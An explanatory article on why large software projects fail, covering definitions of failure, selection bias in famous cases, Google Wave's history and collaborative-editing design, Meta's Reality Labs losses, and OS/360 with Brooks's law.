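# Large software project failures such as Google Wave, and what they suggest about the risks of heavily funded technology development

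## What counts as a failed software project

A software project is an organised effort to build a program or a system of programs, usually to a budget and a deadline. Many take a handful of people a few months, but the largest run for a decade and cost billions. In 2005, *Why Software Fails*, published in IEEE Spectrum, put the cost of automating the health records of Britain's National Health Service at more than $14 billion for development alone. Software projects have gone wrong for about as long as people have attempted them. At a NATO conference in 1968, engineers were already talking of a "software crisis" and complaining about lateness and overspending, problems still familiar to project managers today.

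People use the word "failure" for four different outcomes. The sponsor may cancel the project before it delivers anything, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did in 1994 with its replacement air-traffic-control system. The system may arrive far over budget or far past its deadline, like the automated baggage system that delayed the opening of Denver's new airport until 1995. It may attract few users, like Google Wave, a tool for messaging and shared editing that Google stopped developing in 2010, about a year after unveiling it. Or it may go into daily use and cause harm. Phoenix, the Canadian government's payroll system, paid many public servants wrongly, and Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, showed false shortfalls for which courts convicted innocent branch managers. A single project can fail in more than one of these ways. Denver's baggage system was late,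 and it damaged luggage once it was running.

Counting only cancelled projects can miss money wasted on software that was delivered but failed in use. This kind of failure accounted for most of the waste in nine contracts for custom software examined by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress. According to GAO's *Contracting For Computer Software Development* (1979), the contracts totalled about $6.8 million. Agencies spent $1.95 million on software that was never delivered, $3.2 million on software that was delivered but never successfully used, and $1.3 million on software that they had to rework extensively or later abandoned. Only $119,000, less than 2 per cent, went on software that worked as delivered. One agency paid $2 million for a management information system and then replaced it with a $20,000 system of its own.

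Observers also define failure differently. IEEE Spectrum's *The Making of "Lessons From a Decade of IT Failures"* explains that the magazine's ten-year compilation counted a development project as a failure if it was cancelled, ran far over budget or schedule, or delivered far less than promised. A system delivered on time could pass that test even if nobody wanted it. Varajão and Trigo's *Assessing IT Project Success* therefore separates the success of project management, meaning that the team delivered the agreed work on time and within budget, from the success of the product, meaning that the client uses it and benefits from it. They asked managers of 193 finished projects to rate them. The overall rating was closely related to the client's benefits, with a rank correlation of 0.75 where 1 would be perfect agreement, and only loosely related to cost performance, at 0.36. The managers were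 rating their own work, but even though they are paid to watch the budget, they do not seem to judge a project mainly by cost.

The Open University's *Criteria for judging success* adds that a system can meet its objectives even though they were the wrong ones, which neither the budget nor the number of users would reveal. Whether a project counts as a failure may also depend on who is judging it. In the case study in *A multiple narrative approach to information systems failure*, groups inside one organisation disagreed about the same new software, and its supplier held yet another view.

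### Cost overrun, scope and requirements

Cost overrun is the actual cost of a project divided by the cost its sponsor estimated when approving it, so 2.0 means the project cost twice the estimate. GAO's nine contracts were estimated to cost $3.7 million in total but cost $6.7 million, an overrun of 1.8. They took a total of 20.5 years instead of 10.8.

A project's cost overrun is its actual spending divided by its estimated cost, and people can disagree about both numbers. In 1988, Hilton, Marriott, Budget Rent-A-Car and a subsidiary of American Airlines set out to build Confirm, a reservation system for airlines, hotels and car rental. *Critical Issues in Abandoned Information Systems Development Projects* (Ewusi-Mensah, 1997) reports that the partners estimated the cost at $55.7 million in April 1988 and $72.6 million by September 1989, and had spent $125 million when they cancelled the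 project in July 1992. The overrun is 2.2 using the original estimate and 1.7 using the revised one. IEEE Spectrum puts the spending at $165 million, which would make the overrun 3.0 using the original estimate. Because nobody finished Confirm, both spending figures understate what a working system would have cost.

A project's scope is everything it has undertaken to deliver, and its requirements are the written statement of what the system must do. The scope of a payroll project might include the software, the transfer of old records and the training of clerks, while its requirements might state that the system must pay every employee by the last Friday of the month. Either can grow after work has started, sometimes before anyone has written any code. In one of GAO's cases, an agency's staff never agreed on what a new accounting system should do, and the agency ended up requiring 188 different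 reports from it. Among several other accounting systems, the largest number of reports was 44.

Growth of this kind also makes the cost figures harder to interpret. Ewusi-Mensah notes that Confirm's requirements changed during the project. Part of its overrun may therefore be the cost of building a different system from the one in the partners' first estimate.

### Contracts, products and research

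How much a missed budget or an unmet requirement tells us depends on what sort of effort it was. A contract system has a known customer, such as a government department that hires a firm to build its payroll. GAO likened custom software to a made-to-order suit. The customer can say what it wants, test what arrives and refuse to pay for bad work, at least in principle. (In one of the audited cases the programs arrived in a different programming language from the one the contract called for, and the agency paid anyway.)

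A consumer product has no customer who sets its requirements in advance, so its makers have to guess what people will want. A team can meet every requirement, on time and on budget, and still attract no users.

A research programme is funded work towards a result that nobody yet knows how to reach. There is little basis for estimating its cost, so an overrun is weak evidence of how well people ran it. In *IT Project Failures or Blunders?* (2004), Robert Charette, a consultant on technology risk who has covered software failures for IEEE Spectrum since 2005, reserves the word "failure" for projects that did not work out even though most decisions were correct at the time. In his experience, most cancellations are blunders instead, and he thinks most organisations have too few real failures.

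Projects run into trouble when people fund one kind of work as if it were another. Confirm's developers said that a fixed-price contract had hampered them. A fixed price is meant for routine work, and theirs turned out not to be routine.

The same mixture appears in autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that act towards a goal without a person directing each step, such as driverless cars or AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. A company developing a driverless car is running a research programme until someone works out how to make the car drive safely. After that, it has a consumer product to sell, which passengers may not want. The project can fail because the company runs out of money during the research or finds too few customers later, and it also fails if the car injures people.

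### The trouble with famous failures

Most of what the public knows about failed software projects comes from a few dozen notorious cases. These are weaker evidence than they look, because their failure is what made them notorious. IEEE Spectrum's editors acknowledge that they "handpicked the most interesting and illustrative examples" for their ten-year collection. Government projects dominate that collection because public bodies have to account for their spending, while private companies tend to hide their mistakes.

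GAO gave a similar warning about its nine contracts, some of which had reached the auditors because they had gone badly. In the same audit, GAO also surveyed federal project officers. Of the 112 who answered the question about software that an agency pays for and never uses, only four said it happened more than half the time, and more than three-quarters said it was very rare or never happened. Yet in the nine cases, almost half the money went to software that was delivered but never successfully used. The officers had some reason to judge their own contracts kindly, but the way the cases reached the auditors must explain a good deal of such a wide gap. Writers in the 1980s still cited the audit as proof of a general software crisis.

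Political scientists call this problem selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examines the claim that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Scholars had based it on Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast while their governments kept labour unions weak. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries, including slow growers, on a four-point scale of repression, and the relationship disappeared. Repression accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Geddes allowed that a fuller analysis might still find an effect, but argued that the five original cases could not have settled the question because they included no slow growers for comparison.

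The same goes for anyone who studies only failed projects. As an invented example, suppose an industry runs 1,100 software projects and one in five fails, regardless of size. Suppose also that the press reports three-quarters of the large failures, because they waste a lot of money, but only one in a hundred of the small ones.

| | Projects | Succeeded | Failed | Failure rate | Famous failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
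| Large | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 15 |
| Small | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20% | 2 |

A list of famous failures cannot show whether large projects fail more often than small ones, because it leaves out the projects that succeeded. In this example, 15 of the 17 famous failures were large, so someone who saw only those 17 would probably conclude that size makes projects fail, without knowing that 80 large projects succeeded. Most of the famous failures could be large even if large projects failed less often than small ones. If only 12 of the 100 large projects had failed, and the press had covered failures at the same rates, nine of the eleven famous failures would still be large. The example's figures are hypothetical, so they don't show whether real large projects fail more often.

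Lists of causes have the same weakness. IEEE Spectrum names a dozen common factors in failed projects, among them badly defined requirements, stakeholder politics and immature technology. These are all plausible, but we can't know that they cause failure without knowing how often they also occur in successful projects, and few people check. The magazine gives a small example of the missing evidence when it notes that the group behind Confirm had earlier built Sabre, a hugely successful reservation system. A simple lack of experience with reservations is therefore unlikely to explain Confirm's failure.

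Whether a project counts as a failure can also depend on who writes its history and when. AHRQ PSNet's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (2005), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes three experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. People who knew how an event had turned out tended to see the outcome as more or less inevitable. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, trace the effect partly to memory, since people selectively recall what fits with what they now know and then make a sensible story of it. Project post-mortems are prone to this bias. They also depend on the recollections of managers, who are rarely neutral after the event, as Kransdorff (1996) points out in *Using the benefits of hindsight*.

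Confirm is again a typical example, because much of the testimony on it comes from executives who were blaming one another, some of them in lawsuits. The chief executive of American Airlines' parent company called the project's managers inept, and his subsidiary accused the partners of staffing the project badly. Executives at the subsidiary also blamed the failure on the partners meeting the developers only once a month. That may have been a fatal flaw, but the claim would be more convincing if anyone had counted the successful projects whose partners also met the developers once a month.

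A well-documented case can show in detail how a project failed and that such a failure is possible, but not how often such failures happen or what else would have had to be different for the project to succeed.

People disagree about why the best-known projects failed. Some say projects fail by building what too few people want, and cite Google Wave. Others blame size, because past a certain point nobody can coordinate the work, as the FAA seems to have found. A third group blames the people in charge, whose optimism, incentives and poor oversight let them deceive themselves or others, and cites Phoenix and Horizon. Sceptics reply to all three that surveys overcount failure, and that much of the failure that does occur is worth accepting. These arguments developed mostly from software that its builders had at least some idea how to build. It is much less clear whether they also apply to large,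 costly programmes to build autonomous systems, where the method may be unknown and the customers hypothetical.

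## Google Wave, and the view that projects fail by building what too few people want

Google Wave is a fairly good test of the idea that projects fail because too few people want what they build, since it didn't have several of the usual problems. Its founders had already built Google Maps. They had Google's money and no outside customer to satisfy, and the program they released did most of what they had shown on stage. Millions of people asked to try it, but many of those who got access stopped using it within a few months.

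### From a question about email to cancellation

In 2004 Google bought a mapping start-up from two brothers, Lars and Jens Rasmussen, and turned its prototype into Google Maps. O'Reilly's *Introducing Google Wave*, the opening chapter of a manual for the product, traces Wave to that year, when the brothers asked what email would look like if it were invented today. In the announcement by Google (2009), *Went Walkabout. Brought back Google Wave*, Lars retold Jens's argument that email imitated the paper letter and instant messaging imitated the phone call, although computers could by then do much more than either. Blogs, wikis and shared documents had since appeared as separate tools, and the brothers wondered whether a single medium could cover most of them.

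The brothers pitched the idea to Google's leaders in late 2006, as Computerworld reported, and began work in Sydney the next year. *How many engineers does it take to create a Wave?* (Needle, 2009) reports that three people started the project and five finished a prototype by the end of 2007. Lars wanted to imitate a start-up inside Google and said he believed in small teams, but a year after the prototype was finished the team had fifty people. About 3,000 Google employees were testing the system by the time of the launch, but the brothers had no plan for making money from it. Lars expected to think about revenue once Wave had some success, as Google Maps had run for a year and a half before it carried advertising. Google's leaders did not ask for much justification either. Google co-founder Sergey Brin recalled at the launch that the brothers "just said they were going to build this cool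 thing", a remark that InternetNews' *Google Wave Washes Out* later quoted against the project.

The brothers and their product manager, Stephanie Hannon, showed Wave to about 4,000 developers in San Francisco on 28 May 2009. According to a transcript on the subtitling site Amara, they opened with a plain email-style conversation about a boat trip. They then typed into the same message from several browsers at once, dragged in photographs from the desktop and replayed a wave's history. The audience stood and cheered, and some people waved their laptops. Within a year, the video of the demonstration had more than nine million views.

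Wave was still rough at that point. In July the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that it had about 10,000 users, two-thirds of them developers and most of the rest Google staff, and warned that Wave might be unable to exchange messages with ordinary email when it opened to the public. Google began sending out more than 100,000 invitations on 30 September. In *Surf's up Wednesday* (2009), Google told the new users to expect crashes and admitted that they could not yet remove anyone from a wave or control what other participants were allowed to do.

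Lars Rasmussen described what followed in *Innovation is a Roller Coaster*, which he wrote for HuffPost in May 2010. The first million or so users liked Wave and used it a lot. The roughly five million others who had asked for an invitation were much less forgiving. The share of new users who came back "dropped enormously" in December and January. Early enthusiasts then drifted away too, because their friends were not using it.

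Google opened Wave to everyone on 19 May 2010 and cancelled it eleven weeks later, on 4 August. In the announcement, *Update on Google Wave* (Hölzle, 2010), senior vice president Urs Hölzle wrote that Wave had not attracted as many users as Google would have liked. The number of users is slightly unclear. Rasmussen told eWEEK in May that Wave had more than a million, while Lombardi writes in *Book Excerpt*, a chapter from a book on failed designs, that the lead developer put the number of active users at less than a million. Both figures may be right if the larger one includes people who had signed up and left.

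More than 49,000 people registered on a website to ask Google to keep Wave going. Google instead gave the code to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation that looks after open-source software. Apache Incubator's *Apache Wave Proposal* said that prototypes from two large software firms, Novell and SAP, had already exchanged live edits with Google's system, and Google's *Introducing Apache Wave* (2010) reported rapid progress on a version that anyone could run on their own server. But the Apache project never produced a full release, and the foundation retired it in January 2018.

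### How two people could type in the same place

A wave was a page on a server that mixed a conversation with a document. Participants could add a message at the bottom, reply in the middle of somebody else's paragraph, or rewrite the paragraph. Everyone else saw each letter almost as soon as it was typed.

Live typing is difficult because edits take time to cross a network. Wave would have felt sluggish if browsers had waited for the server to approve each keystroke, so each participant's browser changed its own copy immediately, then sent the edit to the server. Two people's copies could therefore differ for a moment. Wave reconciled them with operational transformation, a technique that the computer scientists Clarence Ellis and Simon Gibbs described in 1989. It adjusts each incoming edit to allow for changes that the person making it had not yet seen.

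Wave expressed an edit as instructions for going through the text from beginning to end, keeping some characters and inserting or deleting others. Suppose Ann and Ben share a wave that contains only the word "cat". Ann types an "h" after the "c" at the same moment as Ben adds an "s" to the end. Ann's edit is "keep 1, insert h, keep 2", and Ben's is "keep 3, insert s". If Ann's browser applied Ben's edit unchanged, it would keep the first three letters of "chat" and put the "s" after them, giving "chast", while Ben's screen would show "chats".

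The program therefore changes each edit to account for the letter the other person added. Ben's edit becomes "keep 4, insert s", and Ann's becomes "keep 1, insert h, keep 3".

| | Ann's copy | Ben's copy |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | cat | cat |
| After each person's own edit | chat | cats |
| After the other's edit, unadjusted | chast | chats |
| After the other's edit, adjusted | chats | chats |

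If *a* and *b* are two edits to the same text, the program has to find adjusted versions *a′* and *b′* such that doing *a* and then *b′* produces the same text as doing *b* and then *a′*. If both people insert something at the same point, the program also needs a fixed rule for which insertion goes first. Wave made each browser wait for the server to acknowledge one batch of edits before sending the next, so the server could keep a single history of each wave rather than a separate one for each participant.

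Operational transformation guarantees that everyone ends up with the same text, but that text may not make sense. If a wave contains "helo" and Ann and Ben each insert the missing "l" at the same time, both will see "helllo".

Rasmussen told Computerworld that live shared editing was not new, and that the novelty was doing it with rich content such as pictures.

### What Google spent

Google published no budget for Wave, and a spokesperson would not tell Computerworld how many developers had worked on it. Reports from 2009 put the team at fifty to about a hundred people, and Lombardi says Wave eventually became a significant expense.

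A rough ceiling on Wave's cost is a little under $110 million, plus the servers. This assumes that a hundred people worked on it for the whole period from January 2007 to August 2010, at $300,000 a year each for pay and overheads. The true figure was probably well below that, since only five people worked on it in the first year. Even the ceiling is less than the partners in Confirm spent on their abandoned reservation system, and less than a hundredth of the cost of automating Britain's health records. Wave is famous because of Google's reputation and the size of the audience, and it would be misleading to count it among the great financial disasters.

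Much of the money spent on Wave seems to have gone on things other than its clever method for shared editing. *Google Wave and the mythical man month* (michaelneale, 2011) is a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, in which an engineer from the Wave team answered questions about what had gone wrong. The engineer estimated that Wave had about a million lines of code, and had since rewritten the shared editing method in about 3,000.

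### Why people stopped using it

The same engineer had noticed that everyone in the industry seemed to think they knew why Wave had failed, but they all gave different reasons.

The invitation system may have contributed to Wave's failure. Google had used the same system for Gmail, but a Gmail user can write to anyone who has an email address, while Wave users could only reach other Wave users. Lombardi explains that people whom Google invited could invite eight friends, who could not invite anyone else. Suppose that invitations had reached one office worker in twenty at random. Someone with nine colleagues would have had a 63 per cent chance (0.95⁹) of finding none of them on Wave. Google's invitations were less scattered than that, but many people still found themselves alone with what Lombardi calls a fancy electronic notebook. Forrester's *RIP Google Wave* recommends that a company testing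 this kind of tool give it to all the members of one team or division, because they already work together.

The invitations can explain Wave's bad start, but they can't easily explain why Google still saw too little growth to continue the project in the summer of 2010, when anyone could join. Lombardi argues that Wave's reputation had already stuck. This is plausible, but some fault besides the invitations would have to account for that reputation.

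The interface could be that fault. Waves looked like a mix of emails and documents but did not behave like either. People who treated the list of waves as an inbox would narrow it with a search, forget the search, and conclude that their waves had vanished. People who treated a wave as an email thread expected new material at the bottom, but anyone could change any part of it. Live typing made it hard to take turns. The technology blogger Robert Scoble complained that dozens of people were typing at him at once and that he did not know where to look. According to Willison (2010), in *Why did Google Wave fail to get significant user adoption?*, individual waves did not have web addresses at first, so nobody could link to one from outside.

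*The Long Wave Goodbye*, an essay from the week after the cancellation, argues more broadly that the ways people communicate are entrenched, which more or less means that attempts to replace them fail. Its author had thought from the first day that Wave was certain to fail, but admits to having said little about it at the time. Doubts that people published in advance carry more weight. O'Reilly's chapter quotes John Naughton of the Guardian, who in June 2009 admired the technology but doubted that anything so complex would become a mainstream product. It also quotes the research firm Gartner, which expected no challenge to the established office systems for five to ten years, if ever.

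Google also never settled what Wave was for. Lombardi collected four definitions, two of them from the same journalist, ranging from "a real-time communication platform" to a hybrid of email, chat and project management software. In September 2009 the team suggested uses such as planning pub crawls and writing design documents. Brew, in *What went wrong with Google Wave?*, recalls that Wave opened on a big, empty screen and left users to work out what to do with it. Brew adds that Microsoft Word has far more features than most people need, but everybody knows what it is mainly for.

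Some people did work out what Wave was good for. By 2010 Google was recommending it for small groups that had to discuss something and write it up together, and Glotzbach (2010), in *Update on Wave for Google Apps*, still called it compelling for that purpose on the day of the cancellation. The former engineer says the team reached the same conclusion when it spent time with its users, but by then it was too late. These users' biggest complaint was that they could not print. *How not to replace email* quotes a member of a small group that had planned a video game on Wave and found it perfect, "but not for any of the reasons they advertised". The group didn't care about the live editing, but they liked sending each other messages full of sketches and then turning the messages into a plan.

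*Why Google Wave failed* (2012), a blog's copy of an anonymous Quora answer, gives a less charitable explanation based on the team's pay. It claims that Google had promised the team start-up-style rewards, with low salaries and large bonuses, and then gradually removed the penalty for failure. Because part of the bonus depended on intermediate goals, the team supposedly cared more about completing features on time than about whether the product was good, and played down outside tests that went badly.

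Nobody has verified this. The anonymous writer admits to not having worked directly on Wave. Contributors to the Hacker News discussion repeated the story, but they took it from Quora, so their comments don't corroborate it. The former engineer confirms that the team talked to users too late but doesn't mention bonuses. The team might have waited simply because it loved its own product. Everyone on it used Wave all day, and Rasmussen wrote that going back to email felt like travelling decades back in time.

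One case isn't enough to separate these causes, and they probably made each other worse. For example, a confusing tool is harder to learn when no colleague is there to explain it. But Google could have found most of these problems before the team reached fifty people by giving an early prototype to a few groups of outsiders in 2008. They would have lost their waves, talked over one another and asked for a print button.

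### What survived

Google said in August 2010 that it would reuse Wave's technology elsewhere. Google Docs gained live letter-by-letter editing that year, and one contributor to michaelneale's thread already thought Wave's most useful feature had moved to Docs. The former engineer published the 3,000-line version of the editing method as ShareJS, a free tool for other programmers. Novell and SAP built products that could connect to Wave. Later tools such as Notion and Microsoft Loop also combine shared pages with conversation, though it is hard to say how much Wave influenced them.

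The success of live editing in Docs shows that many people wanted to type on the same page together. Docs users opened a familiar kind of document, could send a link to anyone, and could ignore live editing until they needed it. There was much less demand for a single new medium to replace email, chat and documents, which was the part of Wave the Rasmussens cared about most.

### Getting the right design

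People who blame failures on a lack of demand often start from a distinction that Lombardi credits to Bill Buxton, a computer scientist and designer. *Getting the design right* means improving a chosen product until it works well, while *getting the right design* means choosing something worth building. Ordinary testing helps with the first but can miss the second completely. In Lombardi's example, a company tests one bottle opener after another and never learns that its customers would prefer screw-top bottles.

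Between May and September 2009, the Wave team concentrated almost entirely on speed, stability, usability and the capacity to serve more people. This work was useful, but nobody had settled what the product was for. The former engineer advises teams to work out what the product is supposed to be before preparing it to serve huge numbers of people, and to talk to users "early. Like, today."

On this view, a sponsor should find out whether people want something before paying for most of it. This is possible even if the technology does not exist yet. In 1983 three IBM researchers, John Gould, John Conti and Todd Hovanyecz, wanted to know whether a typewriter that took dictation would be useful to people. No computer could do this well enough, so they hid a human typist in another room and let the participants believe that a machine was transcribing them. Some versions were at least as good for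 writing letters as handwriting or ordinary dictation.

However, a test of demand can easily measure the wrong thing, as Wave shows. Eric Ries's *The Lean Startup* (2011), the best-known book on testing products cheaply, praises the file-sharing company Dropbox for releasing a short video of its unfinished product. The waiting list grew from 5,000 people to 75,000 overnight, which Ries treats as evidence that customers wanted it. Wave also had a video, and its waiting list ran to millions, but this showed only that people were curious. Google needed to know what share of new users came back, and it learned this only after two and a half years of work.

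Saying that a product failed because too few people wanted it can be circular, since this may only restate that it failed. The claim explains the failure only if a test that could have been run earlier would have shown the same lack of demand. For Wave, such a test probably would have, though one on close-knit teams might have gone rather well.

How many users are too few also depends on how much the sponsor spends. If a product costs *S* dollars a year to run and each user brings in *r* dollars a year, it needs *S*/*r* users to cover its costs. If Wave had charged $5 a month, or $60 a year, it would have needed 500,000 paying users to support a hundred staff at $300,000 each. With its original staff of five, it would have needed 25,000. The former engineer wonders whether Wave might have survived if Google had charged for it, and thinks a team of a few engineers would have had much longer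 to find out what people wanted. Wave had fewer than a million active users, which disappointed Google but might have delighted a small company.

### Reality Labs and Horizon Worlds

Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to mark its bet on the "metaverse", a set of three-dimensional virtual places that people would visit through headsets. Reality Labs, the division in charge of this work, makes Quest headsets, smart glasses and Horizon Worlds, an online world where people meet as cartoon figures and build places of their own. Meta's annual reports give the division's operating losses:

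| Year | Operating loss, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 13.7 |
| 2023 | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 19.2 |

These add up to about $84 billion, several hundred times any plausible figure for Wave. At $60 per user a year, the division would have needed another 320 million paying users to cover its 2025 loss, even if serving them had cost nothing.

Horizon Worlds opened to adults in the United States and Canada in December 2021. In October 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that Meta had hoped for 500,000 monthly users by the end of that year, had since lowered the target to 280,000, and had fewer than 200,000. Most visitors did not return after their first month. The Verge published memos in which the executive in charge of Horizon complained that his staff spent little time in it. Lombardi found something similar at Google, where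 some employees reportedly treated creating a group wave as a joke. Meta has not published regular figures for Horizon Worlds since then. In February 2026 it announced that it would develop the service almost exclusively for mobile phones and separate it from its headsets.

As with Wave, there was demand for a similar product. Roblox, which also offers worlds that its users build, runs on ordinary phones and computers and reported more than 100 million daily users in 2025. It seems that many people want to spend time in virtual worlds but far fewer want to wear a headset to do it.

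The $84 billion in losses also covers headsets, glasses and long-term research, and Meta does not report the cost of Horizon Worlds separately. Some of that spending went into products that people buy. EssilorLuxottica, which makes smart glasses with Meta, said it sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. The glasses look like ordinary glasses and do a few simple things, which fits the demand explanation fairly well. If they become a large business, people may come to see the losses as the cost of building it.

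A lack of demand cannot explain why Meta kept spending. A test of demand saves money only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. Within a year of launching Horizon Worlds, Meta had poor figures on how many users returned, but the division's losses rose in each of the next three years. Google got similar news about Wave and stopped within months.

### Successes that nobody had asked for

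Critics of this view can point to successful products that had no visible demand at first. 3M tried selling its sticky notes in four American cities in 1977, and hardly anyone bought them. The next year it gave away samples in Boise, Idaho, and about nine in ten people who tried them said they would buy more. Rasmussen himself wrote that Google Maps had been through a cycle of excitement and disappointment much like Wave's. If Google had required proof of demand in advance, it might have had no Maps to put advertising on. Weintraub (2010) reported in *Celebrating Google's failures* that Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive at the time, took Wave's end calmly for this sort of reason, telling reporters that Google celebrates its failures.

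The sticky notes case is weaker evidence against early testing than it looks. People in 1977 did not know they wanted the notes, and a survey would probably have missed the demand. But the demand appeared as soon as people had some on their desks, and 3M spent little to find this out. Those who favour early testing can accept that customers are bad at imagining new products, and ask only that a small group keep using one after the novelty has gone.

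Wave is a difficult case for this view because some groups did want it. A consultancy team at Deloitte used it in place of email, and several contributors to the Hacker News thread had run small remote teams on it and missed it badly. Rasmussen thought Google had given up too early. *Google Wave Creator Leaves Google Because It's "Too Unwieldy"* (The Next Web, 2010) discusses an interview in which he said, after leaving for Facebook, that Google had not been patient enough with something so new.

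Eleven weeks of public access is a short trial, but the code remained free for anyone to use for more than seven years after Google stopped developing Wave, and no widely used product came out of the Apache project. This is only weak evidence, since the volunteers had neither Google's money nor its reach, but it suggests that Wave needed more than extra time. Its loyal users wanted a modest tool for small teams, and more time would have helped most if Google had been willing to build that and give up on replacing email.

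If a lack of demand is the main danger, a costly programme to build autonomous systems could produce working machines and still lose its money because people try them and do not come back. The share of people who keep using and paying for the product would be a much better warning of this than cheering audiences, waiting lists or large numbers of first-time users.

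## The view that size and coordination are to blame

Unlike Google Wave, IBM's OS/360 had customers who needed it and used it for years, but IBM delivered it late, at several times the estimated cost, and with faults that took several releases to fix. Its manager, Frederick Brooks, concluded that very large software projects have problems that small ones mostly don't have, because so many people have to divide up the work and make the pieces fit together.

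### OS/360 and the man-month

In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of small and large computers that could run the same programs. IBM says launching the family cost more than $5 billion. Its operating system, OS/360, was the software that shared a computer's memory, storage and printers among the programs running on it.

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) estimated that OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, with more than 1,000 people working on it at the peak. The historians Martin Campbell-Kelly and William Aspray put the software's cost at half a billion dollars, four times the budget, and say IBM finished it in mid-1967, a year late.

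OS/360 was expensive partly because of the kind of program IBM was making. Brooks estimated that a program costs three times as much if strangers must be able to run, repair and extend it, because somebody has to test it thoroughly and write the manuals. The cost also triples if the program has to work as a component of a larger system. OS/360 had to meet both conditions, so by this rule of thumb it cost nine times as much as a simple program that did the same job.

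Brooks put much of the blame on the "man-month", the unit of one person's work for a month that managers used for their estimates. A job of twelve man-months costs about the same whether three people work for four months or twelve people work for one, but twelve people probably can't finish it in a month. Twelve people can reap wheat twelve times faster than one, since they hardly need to talk. Debugging often has to happen in sequence, so extra people don't help much. Most programming falls in between, because people can divide the work but must then keep one another informed.

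### How extra people can slow a project down

In a team of *n* people, each person can pair up with *n* − 1 others. The product *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Growing from ten people to a hundred raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 4,950, a 110-fold increase.

Suppose a project needs *W* person-months of programming, and each pair of people spends *c* person-months between them on keeping their work consistent. The total effort is *W* + *cn*(*n* − 1)/2. Sharing this equally among *n* people gives the time the project takes:

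*T* = *W*/*n* + *c*(*n* − 1)/2

The first term shrinks as the team grows, while the second gets bigger. With invented figures of *W* = 100 and *c* = 0.5, the results are:

| People | Programming, months | Coordination, months | Total, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.25 | 12.25 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.75 | 9.75 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 9.75 | 12.25 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 19.75 | 21 |

In this example, a team of twenty finishes fastest. A team of eighty takes as long as a team of five and costs sixteen times as much. In general, the fastest team has √(2*W*/*c*) people.

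This explains why a team can be too large from the start. Brooks's law instead describes what happens when people join partway through: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks admitted to "oversimplifying outrageously" in stating it.

In Brooks's example, a manager gives three people a job of twelve person-months and expects it to take four months. The first month's work takes them two months. If the manager misjudged only that stage, nine person-months of work remain, and the three will finish a month late. To keep to the four-month schedule, the manager adds two people.

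One of the three experienced people spends the third month training the two newcomers. The other two keep working, which leaves seven person-months of work for the team of five. They could do that in 1.4 months, which would miss the manager's deadline but be more than two weeks faster than the original three. However, the manager had split the job into three parts and now has to split it into five. Suppose this wastes one person-month of finished work and adds three more of testing and coordination. The five then have eleven person-months of work, which takes them 2.2 months, and they finish about a week later than the original three would have.

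Brooks didn't put a number on the cost of splitting the work again, and the result depends on it. In the three months that the project had left, two newcomers could contribute six person-months. Training uses up three of these, because two trainees and a trainer are busy for a month. The newcomers therefore delay the project only if the disruption costs more than another three. More generally, suppose *n* people have *R* person-months left to do, *m* people join, *k* of the old staff train them for *t* months, and the disruption adds *x* person-months of work. The project finishes later if

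(*m* + *k*)*t* + *x* > *mR*/*n*

The right-hand side is what the newcomers could have contributed in the time remaining. It is large early in a project and small near the end, which is why the law is about *late* projects. Extra people can help if they join early, already know the system, or take on work that needs no explanation. Around 1990, Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick found something similar in computer simulations, where adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but didn't always make it later.

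The number of pairs is also an upper limit, since few people on a large project need to talk to everyone else. If a hundred people work in ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, 495 pairs need to talk instead of 4,950. This arrangement works only if the leaders know what their teams need to tell one another.

Brooks thought small teams alone would be too slow to build very large systems. Even if ten excellent programmers were each seven times as productive as an ordinary one, and gained another factor of seven by having fewer people to talk to, OS/360 would have taken them ten years. He preferred Harlan Mills's idea, in which one "surgeon" designs and writes each part of the system while about nine others test, document and assist. A large project could then employ many people but leave the design to a few. For projects already in trouble, he recommended setting a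 new schedule with plenty of time or reducing the amount of work.

### Why large systems grow and fragment

Brooks also warned of a *second-system effect*. Designers tend to be careful with their first system because they know they are inexperienced, and they save their cleverer ideas for the next one, which then gets all of them. Brooks thought OS/360 suffered from this. He cited the 26 bytes of scarce permanent memory it used to handle 31 December correctly in leap years, which an operator could have done by hand. Google Wave also fits the description fairly well, since the Rasmussens had followed a mapping website with an attempt to replace email, chat and shared documents all at once.

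In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication, an idea now known as Conway's law. If two parts of a system have to exchange information, the people designing them must talk to each other to agree on how. If they don't, the parts will probably connect badly or not at all. Conway described an organisation that assigned five people to one compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run), which ended up working in five stages, and three people to another, which worked in three.

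A 2008 study by Nachiappan Nagappan and colleagues offers better evidence than that anecdote. They tried to predict which components of Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system would fail after release. Measures of how the company had organised the work, such as how many engineers had changed a component and how widely they were spread across the management hierarchy, predicted failures better than measures of the code itself. Because the study compared good and bad components of one product, its result doesn't depend on choosing notorious projects.

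Cost models give another reason to expect trouble with size. The best known is COCOMO, which the engineer Barry Boehm derived from 63 projects and published in 1981. It estimates effort as

*E* = *a* × *S*^*b*

where *E* is in person-months and *S* is the size of the program in thousands of lines of code. For software under tight technical constraints, such as air traffic control, Boehm set *a* at 3.6 and *b* at 1.20. A program of 100,000 lines should then take about 900 person-months, and one of a million lines about 14,300. Ten times the code takes nearly sixteen times the effort, so each line costs about 58 per cent more.

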